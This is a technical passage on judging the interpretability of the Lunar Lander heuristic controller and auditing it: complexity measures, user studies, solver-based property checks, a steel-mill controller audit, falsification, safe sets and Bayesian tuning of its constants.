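*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) is the largest functionally grounded study of controllers like the lander's. It uses one proxy for each of Lipton's subtypes of simulatability. The time a computer takes to choose an action is the proxy for the effort of working out that action by hand, and the program's size in bytes is the proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

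Kohler and colleagues began with neural networks that other researchers had already trained to perform the tasks well. They distilled these experts by training simpler models, called students, to imitate them. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, fits the student to the expert's actions in states that the expert visits. The student may then drift into states it has never seen and make worse mistakes there. DAgger reduces this problem by letting the student act, recording what the expert would have done in each state the student reached, and refitting the student to all the data so far. A variant, Q-DAgger, gives more weight to states where a bad action would do the most harm.

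The students were linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, oblique decision trees and small neural networks. At each question, an ordinary tree compares one variable with a threshold, while an oblique tree compares a weighted combination of variables. Varying the sizes of the trees and networks gave 15 types of student. The tasks were eight classic control problems (including both versions of Lunar Lander), four simulated robots and four Atari games in which the policy received the positions of objects instead of the pixels. Repeated runs produced about 40,000 policies, about 35,000 of them for classic control.

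The next step was to translate the policies into plain Python, which Kohler and colleagues call unfolding. An unfolded policy writes out every operation in sequence, with no calls to a library that could hide or speed up the work. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by several of the same authors, reports that trees with 64 questions took an average of 79 microseconds per action as Python programs and 236 as objects in a standard machine learning library. Most of that difference came from the software rather than from how hard the trees were to follow. In the 2025 study, policies of the same type but very different sizes had almost the same measurements before unfolding and different ones afterward.

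For the main comparison, the researchers ran the highest-scoring policy of each type for each task for 100 new episodes on the same processor. They found that a readable policy does not always earn less reward. On Lunar Lander, policies could become faster and smaller up to a point without losing reward. On Pong, only policies above a minimum level of interpretability solved the game, perhaps because a simpler policy is less likely to fit accidental details of its training data. On Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 state variables, none of the distilled policies reached the required score.

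No type of policy was best on every task. The best compromise between reward and simplicity was a small neural network on Lunar Lander and a tree on Pong, whether the researchers measured simplicity by running time or by size. They also trained a statistical model to predict both measures from features of the task. The number of state variables accounted for about 81% of the total importance in predicting running time and about 36% in predicting size. The lander has only eight state variables, so success there is weak evidence about tasks with hundreds.

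A last experiment compared the two measures with the time needed for formal verification. In formal verification, a program called a solver proves a statement about every state in a given range. Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random queries for each task to check whether any state in one range led to an action in another. They timed only the neural networks, and only the queries for which the solver proved that no such state existed. Verification time fell exponentially as the networks became faster and smaller. Simplicity by these measures can therefore help someone look for failures, if the queries are well chosen. They call the design of good queries an open problem, and their own example shows the difficulty. It is about whether a lander close to the ground might push towards the ground, but an upright lander has no engine that does this.

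### What the measures miss about purpose

Kohler and colleagues recruited no participants for the 2025 study and instead validated their measures by comparing the results with earlier work. Trees were simpler than networks when measured by running time, in line with earlier user studies of classifiers. Networks could be simpler than trees with a similar number of parameters when measured by size, in line with Lipton's argument. This agreement is only modest support, because the two measures gave opposite rankings and each ranking had a precedent. A processor's time is also a rough guide to a person's effort, because people find it much easier to compare two decimals than to multiply them, while a modern processor does both almost instantly.

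The bigger limitation is that neither measure has anything to do with purpose. The heuristic's turning correction can be rewritten algebraically as

angle_todo = (0.25 s[0] + 0.5 s[2], limited to ±0.2) − 0.5 s[4] − s[5]

This version always chooses the same actions as the original, with six arithmetic operations instead of seven. It should be slightly faster and shorter, so by both measures it is more interpretable. But the program no longer contains the target angle or the line showing that the lander should lean towards the centre. Deleting every comment and shortening every variable name would reduce the size further.

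Unfolding removes the same kind of information from every policy. One of the unfolded programs in the 2025 paper, for the Mountain Car task, contains the line `y0 = 0.969*s[0] - 30.830*s[1] + 0.575`. A reader can easily evaluate it, but neither the name `y0` nor the three constants show what the line is for. A fitting procedure produced the constants, so no designer had a purpose for each of them.

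Learned controllers for the lander itself raise the same difficulty. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) print a small decision tree that they trained on the continuous version. In one branch, the main engine command is 2.1 × angle + 0.2 and the side engine command is 9.8 × angle − 0.5. If the lander leans left by 0.1 radians, the commands are 0.41 and 0.48, so the main engine runs at about 70% power and the side engines stay off. Working this out takes a few seconds, but it is much harder to say why the main engine's power should depend on the lean and, within that branch, not on height or falling speed.

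### Lines of code and cyclomatic complexity

Software engineers have measured the complexity of programs for decades, and their measures work on controllers too. The simplest is the number of lines, but it depends heavily on formatting. In *lunar_lander.py*, the short formula for the target height takes up three lines because of the comment beside it. The number also falls when a program's workings are hidden. Kohler and colleagues print the same kind of Mountain Car policy in two forms. A person can follow the longer form, which writes out the formulas and comparisons in ten lines, but not the shorter one, which chooses the action with a single call to a library object.

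Cyclomatic complexity is the number of decisions in a piece of code plus one. According to Code Climate, which makes code-quality tools, this equals the number of linearly independent paths through the code. The heuristic has seven if or elif conditions, two of which join a pair of tests with "and" or "or". Counting each joining word as another decision gives nine decisions and a complexity of 10. Tools that count only the conditions give 8.

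These scores make the heuristic look fairly complicated. *facebookresearch / minihack*, an automated report on a research environment's code, classes functions scoring 1 to 5 as simple, 6 to 10 as medium and 11 to 25 as complex. Here Be Pythons' *McCabe*, a guide to a Python complexity checker, warns that code scoring 10 or more is likely to be hard to understand. A function that runs a 64-unit network with matrix operations contains no decisions, so it scores 1. By this measure, a controller with 4,996 unexplained numbers is simpler than the heuristic, because all its complexity is in the data.

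Cyclomatic complexity makes more sense as a guide to testing. Here Be Pythons describes it as an upper limit on the number of test cases needed to exercise every branch, so the heuristic needs at most ten. Code Climate also uses it to measure how hard code is to test, and has a separate score, cognitive complexity, for how hard code is to read. That score rises with each break in the linear flow of the code, and rises further when those breaks are nested. The heuristic's seven conditions alone would put it above the limit of five that Code Climate applied in one of its reports.

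The manual for GNU's complexity tool gives a practical reason to doubt cyclomatic complexity. Its author had used that measure to find the functions that most needed attention, and noticed that some of the functions he found were the wrong ones. He wrote a new tool, ran both on several million lines of code and inspected the functions on which they disagreed. The new scores better matched his sense of which code was hard. This is one programmer's judgement of his own tool, but he did compare the scores with a reader's experience. Counting branches can't reveal that the heuristic's deadband also sets its landing speed.

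### What people report and what they can do

Studies with people can measure understanding more directly, but how well they do so depends on the participants' task. In *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a language model to evolve controllers as Python programs for Lunar Lander and a car-racing game. Twenty graduate students with computer science backgrounds reviewed the programs and reported that they could understand the code and that its detailed comments were particularly helpful.

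This is reported understanding. It shows that programmers found the code approachable, which nobody would say of a list of network weights. But people can feel that they understand a program and still be wrong about what it does. The praise for the comments adds to this concern, because a language model wrote both the comments and the code, and a fluent but incorrect comment can make a line seem clear.

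The 2024 study by Kohler and colleagues also relied on ratings. Nineteen machine learning practitioners compared Pong policies produced by four methods. They rated how well they could detect the importance of each input, see how each element affected the action, and check that the policy chose the right action for the right reasons. The researchers' own tree programs received the highest ratings on all three. These questions are more precise than asking whether someone understands the code, but the participants were still judging their own abilities.

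Paleja and colleagues ran an online study with 34 participants, whose average age was 25, using controllers for two simulated driving tasks. Each participant saw a learned tree, a written paragraph stating the same kind of rules, and a neural network. For each one, participants calculated the acceleration and lane-change outputs for three sets of inputs and received a score out of six. This is forward simulation in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense. The researchers also recorded the time taken and had participants rate each controller on a 13-item questionnaire.

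Participants calculated the tree's outputs more accurately than the network's, and the difference was statistically significant. They were also significantly faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable. The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly on any of the three measures, which suggests that the simplicity of the rules mattered more than how they were presented. The advantage over the network appeared in both driving tasks.

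Unexpectedly, practice did not help, and participants were fastest and most accurate on their first attempt. Paleja and colleagues suggest that people became tired or that the first questions were easier. The researchers also showed some participants a picture of the traffic situation, expecting it to make the controllers more interpretable, but it brought no significant improvement, and average accuracy was slightly lower with the picture. With 34 people spread over four groups, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result fits the task, because a person can follow a tree's questions and do its sums without knowing that it drives a car. A high score is therefore good evidence that someone can compute the output, but very weak evidence that they know what any part is for.

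Other questions with right and wrong answers can test whether someone understands how a controller's output changes with its inputs. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a survey of multiple-choice questions about mathematical formulas. Some questions asked for a formula's output, and others asked how the formula behaved as one variable moved through a range. The paper used the second kind to measure decomposability. To test whether someone understands how the heuristic's two corrections compete, a similar question could ask which engine fires in the worked state as the lander's falling speed rises from 3 to 6 units a second.

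Editing a controller is a stricter check of understanding, because the edited program either does what the editor predicted or doesn't. The 2024 paper by Kohler and colleagues includes several such edits. The Pong program used the opponent's vertical position in one of its six tests, although a player should be watching the ball. The two positions are 99.9% correlated in ordinary play, so the mistake did no visible harm there. When the researchers replaced the opponent's position with the ball's, the program played equally well in the original game and no longer did worse in a version where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. In Seaquest, where the score gives no points for rescuing each diver, they added one line telling the submarine to surface once it had a diver on board. It then rescued at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%.

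These edits are strong evidence that the researchers could predict the effects of changing the programs. But the 19 practitioners who rated the policies did not make the edits, and the researchers already knew from earlier work what was wrong in both games. Finding such a flaw without being told it exists is harder, and neither the ratings nor the calculations in Paleja and colleagues' study measure how well people do it.

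## Testing and auditing a readable controller

A reader of the heuristic can guess where it might fail, and an audit finds out whether it does. A full audit of a small controller has six steps:

1. Measure the return over many episodes, each with its own random seed, a number that fixes the random choices so that anyone can repeat the flight.
2. Replay the worst episodes and work out what went wrong.
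3. Write down properties, which are precise statements about behaviour.
4. Test the properties on random and extreme states.
5. Prove the properties that are simple enough to prove.
6. Change the gravity and the wind, and measure again.

### The repository's own test

Gym's developers automated a much shorter check, which Qodo's *Validating Environment Implementation Tests in OpenAI Gym* reproduces. The test runs the heuristic once in version 2 of the lander, with the seed fixed at 1, and passes if the return is above 100.

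By the earlier arithmetic for a typical landing, a lander that crashes on the pad gets a return of about 30 at most, and one that lands safely halfway between the pad and the edge of the screen gets about 180. The test therefore detects a crash but not a poor landing. Its result changes only if someone changes the physics, the reward or the heuristic. That suits a test of the environment, which is how its docstring describes it, but one flight can't show how often the heuristic lands.

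### Errors that a landing does not reveal

One successful landing is a weak test even of the environment. The Farama Foundation lists two bugs in the lander's code, and the heuristic lands despite both.

The first bug concerns the side engines. The program should place them at a fixed height on the lander's body at any lean, but *lunar_lander.py* uses the number 17 for the horizontal part of this offset and a constant equal to 14 for the vertical part. The engines therefore sit 14 drawing units up the body from the lander's reference point when it is upright, and 17 when it is on its side. Side thrust acts on a longer lever as the lean increases, so the same burst turns the lander more. At a lean of 0.4 radians, the most the heuristic aims for, the engines are only about 3% further out. The controller measures the angle at every step and corrects for this small difference, so the bug goes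 unnoticed.

The second bug, the inconsistent scaling of positions and velocities, also distorts the reward, because the shaping formula combines the scaled values as if they had the same units. In physical units, the penalty for a speed of 1 unit a second is 20 points sideways but 13 downward. For distance the imbalance is reversed, with a penalty of 15 points for each unit of height and 10 for each unit to the side. Nothing in the documentation suggests that anyone intended these ratios.

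Both mistakes were in Gym's source code by 2022, and the documentation for the current version still lists them. Anyone reading the code can see the 17 beside a constant named for the engine's height, but only someone who knows what the line should do can recognize it as a mistake. Fixing either bug would also change every flight slightly, so old scores would no longer be comparable with new ones.

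An older version of the Farama Foundation's documentation, using wording that dates from Gym, wrongly describes the 100 points gained for landing or lost for crashing as an additional reward. According to the current page, they replace the last step's reward. If they were added instead, a lander that hit the ground at 7.5 units a second and stopped immediately would earn about 100 points for losing its speed, which would cancel the crash penalty.

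### Many seeds, and the worst of them

The clearest published measurement of the unmodified heuristic is the 90% success rate that Zhu and colleagues report for the four-action version. Such a figure becomes more precise with more flights. If 90 of 100 flights succeed, the true rate could plausibly be from 83% to 94%. With 1,000 flights at the same success rate, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%.

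The heuristic fails one time in ten, but it still compared well with trained networks in one study. *LISPR* (2020), which presents a method for learning with help from an existing controller, found that the heuristic was usually slightly better than the final learned policies. This left the learner too little room to improve, so the study used a deliberately damaged version of the heuristic that fired the main engine at full throttle whenever the lander was too far from the pad. The learning curves average only three runs, and newer learning methods may do better.

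Average return can hide failures of this kind. Suppose nine flights in ten return 230 and the tenth crashes near the pad with a return of zero. The average is 207, above the 200 points that count as a solution. *Exploration strategies for Gaussian process bandit optimization with inference regret guarantees* treats a lander controller as tuned if its mean return over 50 fixed terrains is at least 200. With the same returns, a controller could crash on six of the 50 terrains and still count as tuned.

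With these returns, an average over 50 episodes has a margin of error of about 19 points, too wide to show whether the true average is above 200. With 1,000 episodes, the margin is about 4 points. *Batch Bayesian Optimization for Replicable Experimental Design* (2023) suggests that the noise also depends on the controller, because controllers with good settings land consistently, while some with bad settings vary widely from flight to flight. An auditor should therefore report the failure rate and the lowest returns as well as the mean.

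The auditor next replays each failure, records the lean, speed and ground height when the first leg touches, and groups the crashes by cause. Zhu and colleagues didn't need to do this because they wanted successful flights as training examples and discarded the rest, so their 10% failure figure isn't broken down by cause.

### Three possible causes in the code

The heuristic's code suggests three causes to look for. There are no published crash counts for any of them, so each is a prediction to check against the replays.

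The heuristic stops steering as soon as one leg touches the ground. If the lander arrives leaning, or touches a slope, it pivots on that leg with its side engines off and could tip over. The main engine can still fire if the lander is falling faster than 0.75 units a second, and on a tilted lander some of that thrust goes sideways.

*Neural-encoding Human Experts' Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports the opposite fault in two kinds of learned policy, which tended to land successfully and then keep firing their side engines. One of the methods starts from hand-written rules, and the researchers added extra checks to those rules for whether both legs were down. Firing after touchdown wastes fuel and can stop the lander from coming to rest, in which case it doesn't earn the final 100 points. The heuristic's override prevents this, but it takes effect after one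 leg touches rather than two. An auditor can test the effect of requiring both legs by changing the "or" between the two leg contacts to "and" and rerunning the same seeds.

The heuristic also ignores the terrain, and four units from the centre it may hold the lander only about 0.8 units above pad level. Based on the terrain code, the ground there is higher than that in about 12% of episodes on each side. Only a lander that drifts that far out while low is in danger. If it touches a hill, the leg contact also switches off its steering, and the lander might tip over, slide or settle on the slope. If it settles, the environment still awards the 100 points for coming to rest, so a lower return may be the only sign of trouble.

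In the four-action version, the lander cannot brake and turn at the same time, so an angle error raises the speed at which braking starts. Just above the pad, if the lander isn't turning but is 0.2 radians from its target angle, the main engine doesn't fire until the lander is falling faster than 1.5 units a second, twice the usual limit. With an error of 0.8 radians, from full lean one way to full lean the other, the limit is 6 units a second. Such a large error is unlikely near the ground, but a late gust or a bounce could cause a smaller one. Flying the same seeds in the continuous version, which can fire both engines at once, would help show how many crashes come from this conflict, though the comparison would be imperfect because that version also tends to touch down slightly faster.

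### Properties of the heuristic

Properties can describe a single action or a whole flight. Single-action properties are much easier to check because they don't involve the simulator's physics. Here are four for the four-action version:

| Property | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| Mirroring the state left to right swaps the two side engines and changes nothing else | Yes, for every state |
| If the main engine fires, it would also fire if the lander were falling faster | Yes, for every state |
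| The side engines stay off while a leg touches the ground | Yes, for every state |
| The main engine fires only if the lander leans less than 45 degrees | No |

The first three follow from the formulas by simple algebra. The heuristic doesn't guarantee the fourth, even though it limits the target lean to 0.4 radians. In the state (0, 0.5, 0, −0.8, 1.0, −0.5, 0, 0), the lander is above the pad, falling at 6 units a second and leaning left by 57 degrees, but turning back upright at 1.25 radians a second. The turning correction is (0 − 1.0) × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0 and the height correction is −0.25 + 0.4 = 0.15, so the main engine fires, and most of its thrust goes sideways.

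The derivative term causes this because it makes the heuristic respond to the angle projected 0.8 seconds ahead, when this lander would be upright. If it rotates fast enough, the main engine could even fire while the lander is upside down. An ordinary flight may never reach such a state, so the auditor needs to look at simulated flights as well as formulas.

Most test states drawn evenly from the documentation's declared ranges could never occur. The range for vertical velocity, for example, extends to −10, which is a fall of 75 units a second, while a lander that drops from rest at its starting height hits the ground at about 14. It's better to start with states recorded from real flights, vary them slightly, and add a separate set of extremes such as a steep lean close to the ground.

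A solver can check whether a property of the controller holds in every state, which random tests cannot do. Z3, a widely used solver for logical and arithmetic constraints, either finds a counterexample for the auditor to examine or proves that none exists. The heuristic suits this method well because it contains only sums, multiplication by constants, absolute values and comparisons. Researchers also apply solvers to decision trees extracted from trained networks.

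### An audit of 174 steel-rolling controllers

Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) carried out a much larger audit of this kind in *From Language Models to Control Policies*. Their controllers run a simulated steel mill, which thins a hot slab in a series of passes through rollers. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. It receives ten numbers, including the slab's thickness, temperature and grain size, and a mask that marks which settings are physically possible. The mill skips any reduction of less than 1 mm. An episode ends when the slab reaches its target thickness or after 25 passes.

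A language model wrote the controllers as readable Python functions and revised them using feedback from the simulator. The researchers then put 174 of them through an automatic audit with five layers:

1. Twenty-nine checks of the code's structure look for problems such as forbidden imports, unsafe division and missing return values.
2. Interval analysis follows ranges of values through the arithmetic. A thickness of 5 to 110 mm minus a target of 5 to 15 mm, for example, gives a difference of −10 to 105 mm.
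3. A catalogue of 11 properties states what a controller should do.
4. Z3 tries to prove those properties for all valid inputs.
5. The audit runs each controller on 200 random inputs and seven edge cases, and uses them to test the properties that Z3 couldn't handle.

The whole audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per controller. Z3 proved all three safety properties for all 174: a controller never removes more than the remaining excess thickness, never exceeds the mill's limit for one pass and never requests a negative reduction. Other properties compare a controller's responses to two inputs that differ in one variable, so the audit translates the code twice and asks Z3 to compare the results. These were harder to prove:

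| Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Left to testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three safety properties | 174 | 0 | 0 |
| A thicker slab gets a larger reduction | 0 | 0 | 174 |
| A smaller grain size leads to a longer wait | 98 | 0 | 76 |
| A higher force leads to slower rolling | 45 | 2 | 127 |

The safety result is valid but limited. The simulator already enforces the mask, which rules out unsafe reductions, so the proofs mainly show that the controllers would stay within the mask without that enforcement. The three properties also cover only the actions a controller requests, not the forces that result. The highest-scoring controller satisfied all three properties but exceeded the mill's force or torque limit 13 times in 81 test cases. A simple hand-written controller did so four times.

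The highest-scoring controller had two further faults. One was dead code, which is code that can never run. A branch near the end of the rolling process splits the last reduction into two gentler passes, but an earlier line already completes the reduction in every case where the branch would apply. A reader could easily and mistakenly conclude from the branch that the controller is cautious near the target. The controller also passed the group of structural checks that looks for dead paths.

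The other fault stopped the mill from making progress. On one job, the controller had to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm. At 5.400015 mm, the slab had 3.400015 mm left to remove, but the mask allowed at most 3.4 mm. The controller takes its finishing pass only if the whole remainder fits within the allowed reduction. Because the remainder was 0.000015 mm too large, the controller used its ordinary formula and requested a reduction of 0.5 mm. The mill skipped the pass because it was under 1 mm, so the state stayed the same and the controller repeated the request until the episode ended.

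The controller failed to finish five of the 42 jobs that the researchers designed to differ from those used in the search, while the hand-written controller failed on two. None of the 11 properties covered the stall, because a controller that does nothing never overshoots. Siboni and colleagues give a rule that would have caught the stall. It requires the controller to request at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mask allows a 1 mm pass.

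The 2 mm target was thinner than any the audit had considered, but the same flaw exists within the audited range, and none of the 207 test inputs exposed it. With a target of 5 mm, the controller outputs a reduction of 2.0 mm at a thickness of 7.00 mm but only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm. This breaks the rule that a thicker slab should get a larger reduction, and the mill would also skip a 0.7 mm pass.

### Faults in the audit itself

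Running the audit on so many controllers also exposed five faults in the audit program, which the researchers fixed before reporting their results. Two caused false alarms about correct controllers. The tests used masks that were one entry too short, which affected 11 controllers, and masks that allowed settings the real mill blocks, which affected 11 more. Two others caused crashes, one in the interval analysis and one when the tests ran the hand-written controller.

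The fifth fault was worse because it produced false proofs. When the program that translates Python for Z3 couldn't translate a line that set a variable, it sometimes kept the variable's old value. As a result, Z3 analysed a version of the highest-scoring controller that always requested a reduction of zero. A constant never decreases as the slab gets thicker, so Z3 "proved" the rule about thicker slabs, which the real controller breaks. The audit had reported this rule as proved for 63 controllers and disproved for 45, but none of those results was valid. The corrected translator discards any value it can't work out and leaves the property to testing, so the table shows no proofs for that rule.

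A separate mistake affected the rule about grain size and waiting time. The audit compared a fixed formula with itself instead of examining the controller, so it proved the rule for all 174 controllers. The corrected audit proved it for 98. Testing the audit on controllers with known faults, to confirm that it rejects them, is a simple precaution against such errors.

### Could the lander stall?

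The steel mill's stall suggests checking whether the lander heuristic can hover indefinitely. Outside the pad, which extends 2 units from the centre, even a motionless upright lander has a turning correction above 0.05, so the heuristic steers it inward. Within about 1.8 units, the heuristic lets the lander down to pad level. Between 1.8 and 2 units, however, the four-action version gives a motionless upright lander no steering and enough thrust to hover a few hundredths of a unit above pad level.

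A long stall is unlikely, because the strip is very narrow and random variation in the engine's thrust would probably push the lander out of it. It is still worth testing for one with a flight property, such as "every flight comes to rest within 1,000 steps". The demonstration at the end of the source file would not detect a stall, because it creates the lander without the usual step limit and would keep running.

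### Changing gravity and wind

Gravity can be set from just above zero to just below 12, and the default is 10. At the default, a lander that starts at rest exceeds the heuristic's speed limit as it falls, then brakes back within it at a height of just over 4 units. At a gravity of 12, the main engine's thrust is about 1.5 times the lander's weight, down from 1.7 at the default. By the same calculation, the lander then gets back within the limit only about 0.7 units above the pad. It has to brake almost all the way down, and it can't brake during steps spent turning. Crashes should therefore become more common as gravity approaches 12, especially after a strong sideways push.

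Weak gravity causes a different problem. A lighter lander needs less thrust to stay up, so the same lean pushes it sideways less strongly. At a gravity of 2, the simplified equation for sideways motion becomes

sideways acceleration = −0.1x − 0.4vx

The lander then takes about five seconds to reduce its sideways error to a third and overshoots the centre by about 8%. Landings should take longer and end further from the centre.

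Version 3 of the environment is the better choice for an audit with wind because it fixed how the wind resets. In version 2, the episode's seed does not control where the wind pattern starts, so two flights with the same seed can have different winds. The auditor should vary the sideways wind and the twisting force separately and then together.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (2026) tests a learned lander in a similar way. The researchers vary the outside force, thrust misalignment and loss of engine efficiency, one at a time and in combination, and include values beyond the training range. They also train a second network to choose the sequence of disturbances that harms the landing most. This network can find a badly timed gust that random wind would rarely produce.

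Results from another simulated lander suggest why a controller tuned for one set of conditions needs these tests. *End-to-end QP-based policies* (2026) studies a lander whose fuel sloshes, an effect the controller's internal model leaves out. It compares a controller tuned for a single fixed pattern of sloshing with an otherwise identical one tuned for a range of patterns. The second controller's worst landing error was less than a third of the first one's. The heuristic's author most likely also chose its constants under one set of conditions, with default gravity and still air.

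### Searching for failing starts

Testing with random seeds is an inefficient way to find rare failures, so falsification uses an optimiser to search for them. The auditor writes a specification and defines a robustness value, which is positive if a flight meets the specification and negative if it breaks it. A higher positive value means a larger safety margin. The optimiser tries to minimise this value, using the results so far to choose the next starting conditions.

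Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, tried this on a trained neural network that flew the lander. They varied the starting position and velocity, and required the lander to stay near the centre line, lean less than 45 degrees and rotate no faster than 0.2 radians a second. Their optimiser used a statistical model of the robustness value to choose which starting conditions to test next. Over ten experiments of 35 iterations each, the lowest value it found averaged −0.55, compared with −0.29 for random search.

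They also tested a method that runs some of the flights in a less accurate simulator, with noisy or rounded measurements. It needed 20% to 23% fewer flights in the accurate simulator and still found more violations than random search. The lowest values it found averaged −0.36 with noisy measurements and −0.49 with rounded ones, so on this task, saving flights meant finding somewhat less severe failures.

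How serious a violation is depends on the specification. The heuristic has to rotate the lander to change its lean, and turning from upright to 0.4 radians at 0.2 radians a second would take two seconds, most of a normal descent. Many of its safe landings would therefore break the rotation rule. A better specification for auditing the heuristic would limit the speed and lean at touchdown.

Each counterexample that falsification finds is a real failure in the simulator, and the auditor can replay it. If the search finds none, failures may still exist in places it didn't try. The heuristic is easy to test this way because the random push at the start consists of only two numbers. A grid of 100 values for each would take 10,000 short flights per terrain and produce a map of which pushes end in a crash.

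### Computing safe sets

Safe sets approach the problem from the other side. A safe set contains every state from which some sequence of actions can keep the system out of danger for a given time. The standard calculation uses a function ℓ that is negative in unsafe states and at least zero elsewhere. It assigns each state the value

V(state) = the highest, over all possible controls, of the lowest ℓ along the flight

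If V is at least zero, some control keeps the lander safe. If V is negative, no control can.

Liu, Cho and Choi (2026), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty*, computed safe sets for a simplified lander with six state variables. They took the form of the equations of motion as known, estimated the strength of the engines from five short flights with noisy measurements, and then assumed the worst case among the plausible strengths. They proved that the resulting safe set lies entirely inside the true one with a probability of at least 90%, if the assumptions about the equations and the noise are correct.

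That guarantee applies to the exact solution, but computing it for six variables would require an impractically large grid. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to approximate the solution, and the guarantee does not cover this approximation. They tested the network from 1,000 starting states that it classed as safe, using the true physics and the controller derived from the network. The lander stayed within its limits for four seconds in 981 cases. With a second network, trained with exact knowledge of the engines, it did so in only 946, although an exact solution would have kept it safe in all 1,000. The cautious method probably did better because it excludes states near the boundary, where a small error in the network can cause a failure.

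The test is also easier than the Gymnasium task in two ways. Its main engine can produce thrust equal to 30 times the lander's weight, compared with 1.7 times in Gymnasium, and the lander only has to stay within a region of the air and below certain speeds, not land.

A safe set describes what the best possible controller could do, so it doesn't certify the heuristic. To certify the heuristic, an auditor would have to repeat the calculation using the heuristic's action at every state instead of the best one. The ordinary safe set would still help explain the one landing in ten that fails. If the starting push puts the lander outside the true safe set, no controller could have saved it, so changing the heuristic's constants won't help. A better controller could have landed from any start inside the set.

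## Tuning the numbers while keeping the structure

If an audit shows that the heuristic crashes too often, the simplest repair is to change its constants without changing the rest of the program. A person can do this by hand, but researchers have also used search programs, and the heuristic has become a common test problem for them. This tuning keeps the program's structure, so a reader who understood the original loses only the understanding that depended on the particular numbers.

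### The constants as twelve parameters

Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues (2019) introduced the benchmark in *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* as one of several tests for a new search method. They describe a handcrafted controller whose twelve parameters set linear score functions of the state and the thresholds that decide which action takes priority. *Sample-Then-Optimize Batch Neural Thompson Sampling* (2022) and *Batch Bayesian Optimization for Replicable Experimental Design* both identify this controller as the heuristic in Gym's source file.

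The four-action heuristic has eleven constants. The zero that it assigns to the turning correction after a leg touches the ground makes twelve. With a parameter in each place, the function becomes:

```
angle_targ = w1*s[0] + w2*s[2], limited to the range from -w3 to w3
hover_targ = w4*|s[0]|
angle_todo = w5*(angle_targ - s[4]) - w6*s[5]
hover_todo = w7*(hover_targ - s[1]) - w8*s[3]

if either leg touches the ground:
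    angle_todo = w9
    hover_todo = -w10*s[3]

if hover_todo > |angle_todo| and hover_todo > w11:  main engine
otherwise, if angle_todo < -w12:                    right engine
otherwise, if angle_todo > w12:                     left engine
otherwise:                                          do nothing
```

| Parameter | Role | Original value |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | Target lean per unit of sideways position | 0.5 |
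| w2 | Target lean per unit of sideways velocity | 1.0 |
| w3 | Limit on the target lean | 0.4 |
| w4 | Slope of the target height | 0.55 |
| w5 | Gain on the angle error | 0.5 |
| w6 | Gain on the turning speed | 1.0 |
| w7 | Gain on the height error | 0.5 |
| w8 | Gain on the vertical velocity | 0.5 |
| w9 | Turning correction after contact | 0 |
| w10 | Gain on the vertical velocity after contact | 0.5 |
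| w11 | Deadband limit for the main engine | 0.05 |
| w12 | Deadband limit for the side engines | 0.05 |

The score for a setting of the twelve numbers is the mean return over 50 flights. Eriksson and colleagues generated the 50 terrains, starting positions and starting velocities at random and used the same ones for every setting. They stopped each flight after 1,000 steps and scored it as a crash if the lander had not landed by then. The search program receives only the mean return.

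### Bayesian optimisation

Each score requires 50 flights, so the settings to test are worth choosing carefully. Bayesian optimisation uses the scores so far to pick the next setting. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts a score for every untested setting and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The uncertainty is small near tested settings and large elsewhere. A formula called an acquisition function combines the prediction and the uncertainty into a measure of how worthwhile a test would be, which increases with both. The program tests the setting with the highest value, adds the result to its data, refits the model and repeats.

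Eriksson and colleagues argue that a single model of the whole range works badly with many parameters. It assumes the score varies equally smoothly everywhere and leads the program to run too many tests on remote, uncertain settings. Their method, TuRBO, models the score only within a box around the best setting so far. The box doubles in size after several successes in a row and halves after a run of failures. Once it becomes very small, the program discards it and starts another.

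The lander test allowed 1,500 settings of the constants, or 75,000 flights. TuRBO found constants that performed better than the originals, both with one box and with five boxes at once. Two older search methods also beat the originals.

### The 2026 results

*Exploration strategies for Gaussian process bandit optimization with inference regret guarantees* (October 2026) lets each of the same twelve parameters range from 0 to 2, which includes all the original constants. Each run tests 400 settings, including 24 initial ones, on 50 terrains that stay the same throughout the run. The researchers ran each method 30 times and counted a controller as tuned if its mean return reached 200.

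The researchers focused on the setting that a search finally recommends. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation can abandon a region after a few poor scores and so never correct its model's errors there. They therefore replaced some of the model's choices with random settings, at a rate that fell to about 30% by the end of a run. This raised the mean return of the recommended controllers over the 30 runs. Picking settings far from all the earlier ones also helped.

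Two of the study's runs, which shared the same terrains and initial settings, show the difference. The ordinary search stayed near 120 points from the 90th evaluation to the 399th, while the search with random tests rose from 154 to 285. By the earlier arithmetic, a safe landing earns about 230 points plus roughly 50 for losing the initial speed, so a mean of 285 implies that the lander crashed on few, if any, of those 50 terrains.

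In that run, the ordinary search probably did worse than the heuristic's author did by hand. With the original constants, the heuristic lands about nine times in ten, which should give an average score above 200. Those constants were within the search range, but neither search had any information about where. Someone who wants a better lander, rather than a comparison of search methods, could include them among the 24 initial settings.

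Studies of the benchmark compare search methods by return, and none seems to print the twelve tuned numbers. This is reasonable for optimisation research, but it means that readers cannot check whether the numbers in the resulting controllers still make sense.

### Fitting to fifty terrains

*High dimensional Bayesian Optimization via Condensing-Expansion Projection* (2024) also maximises the average over a fixed set of 50 terrains and starts. Using the same set makes the comparison between settings fair, but the search can favour settings that happen to suit those 50. The returns of 120 and 285 in the October 2026 study are averages over the same terrains used for tuning, so they may overstate how well the controllers would fly on other terrains.

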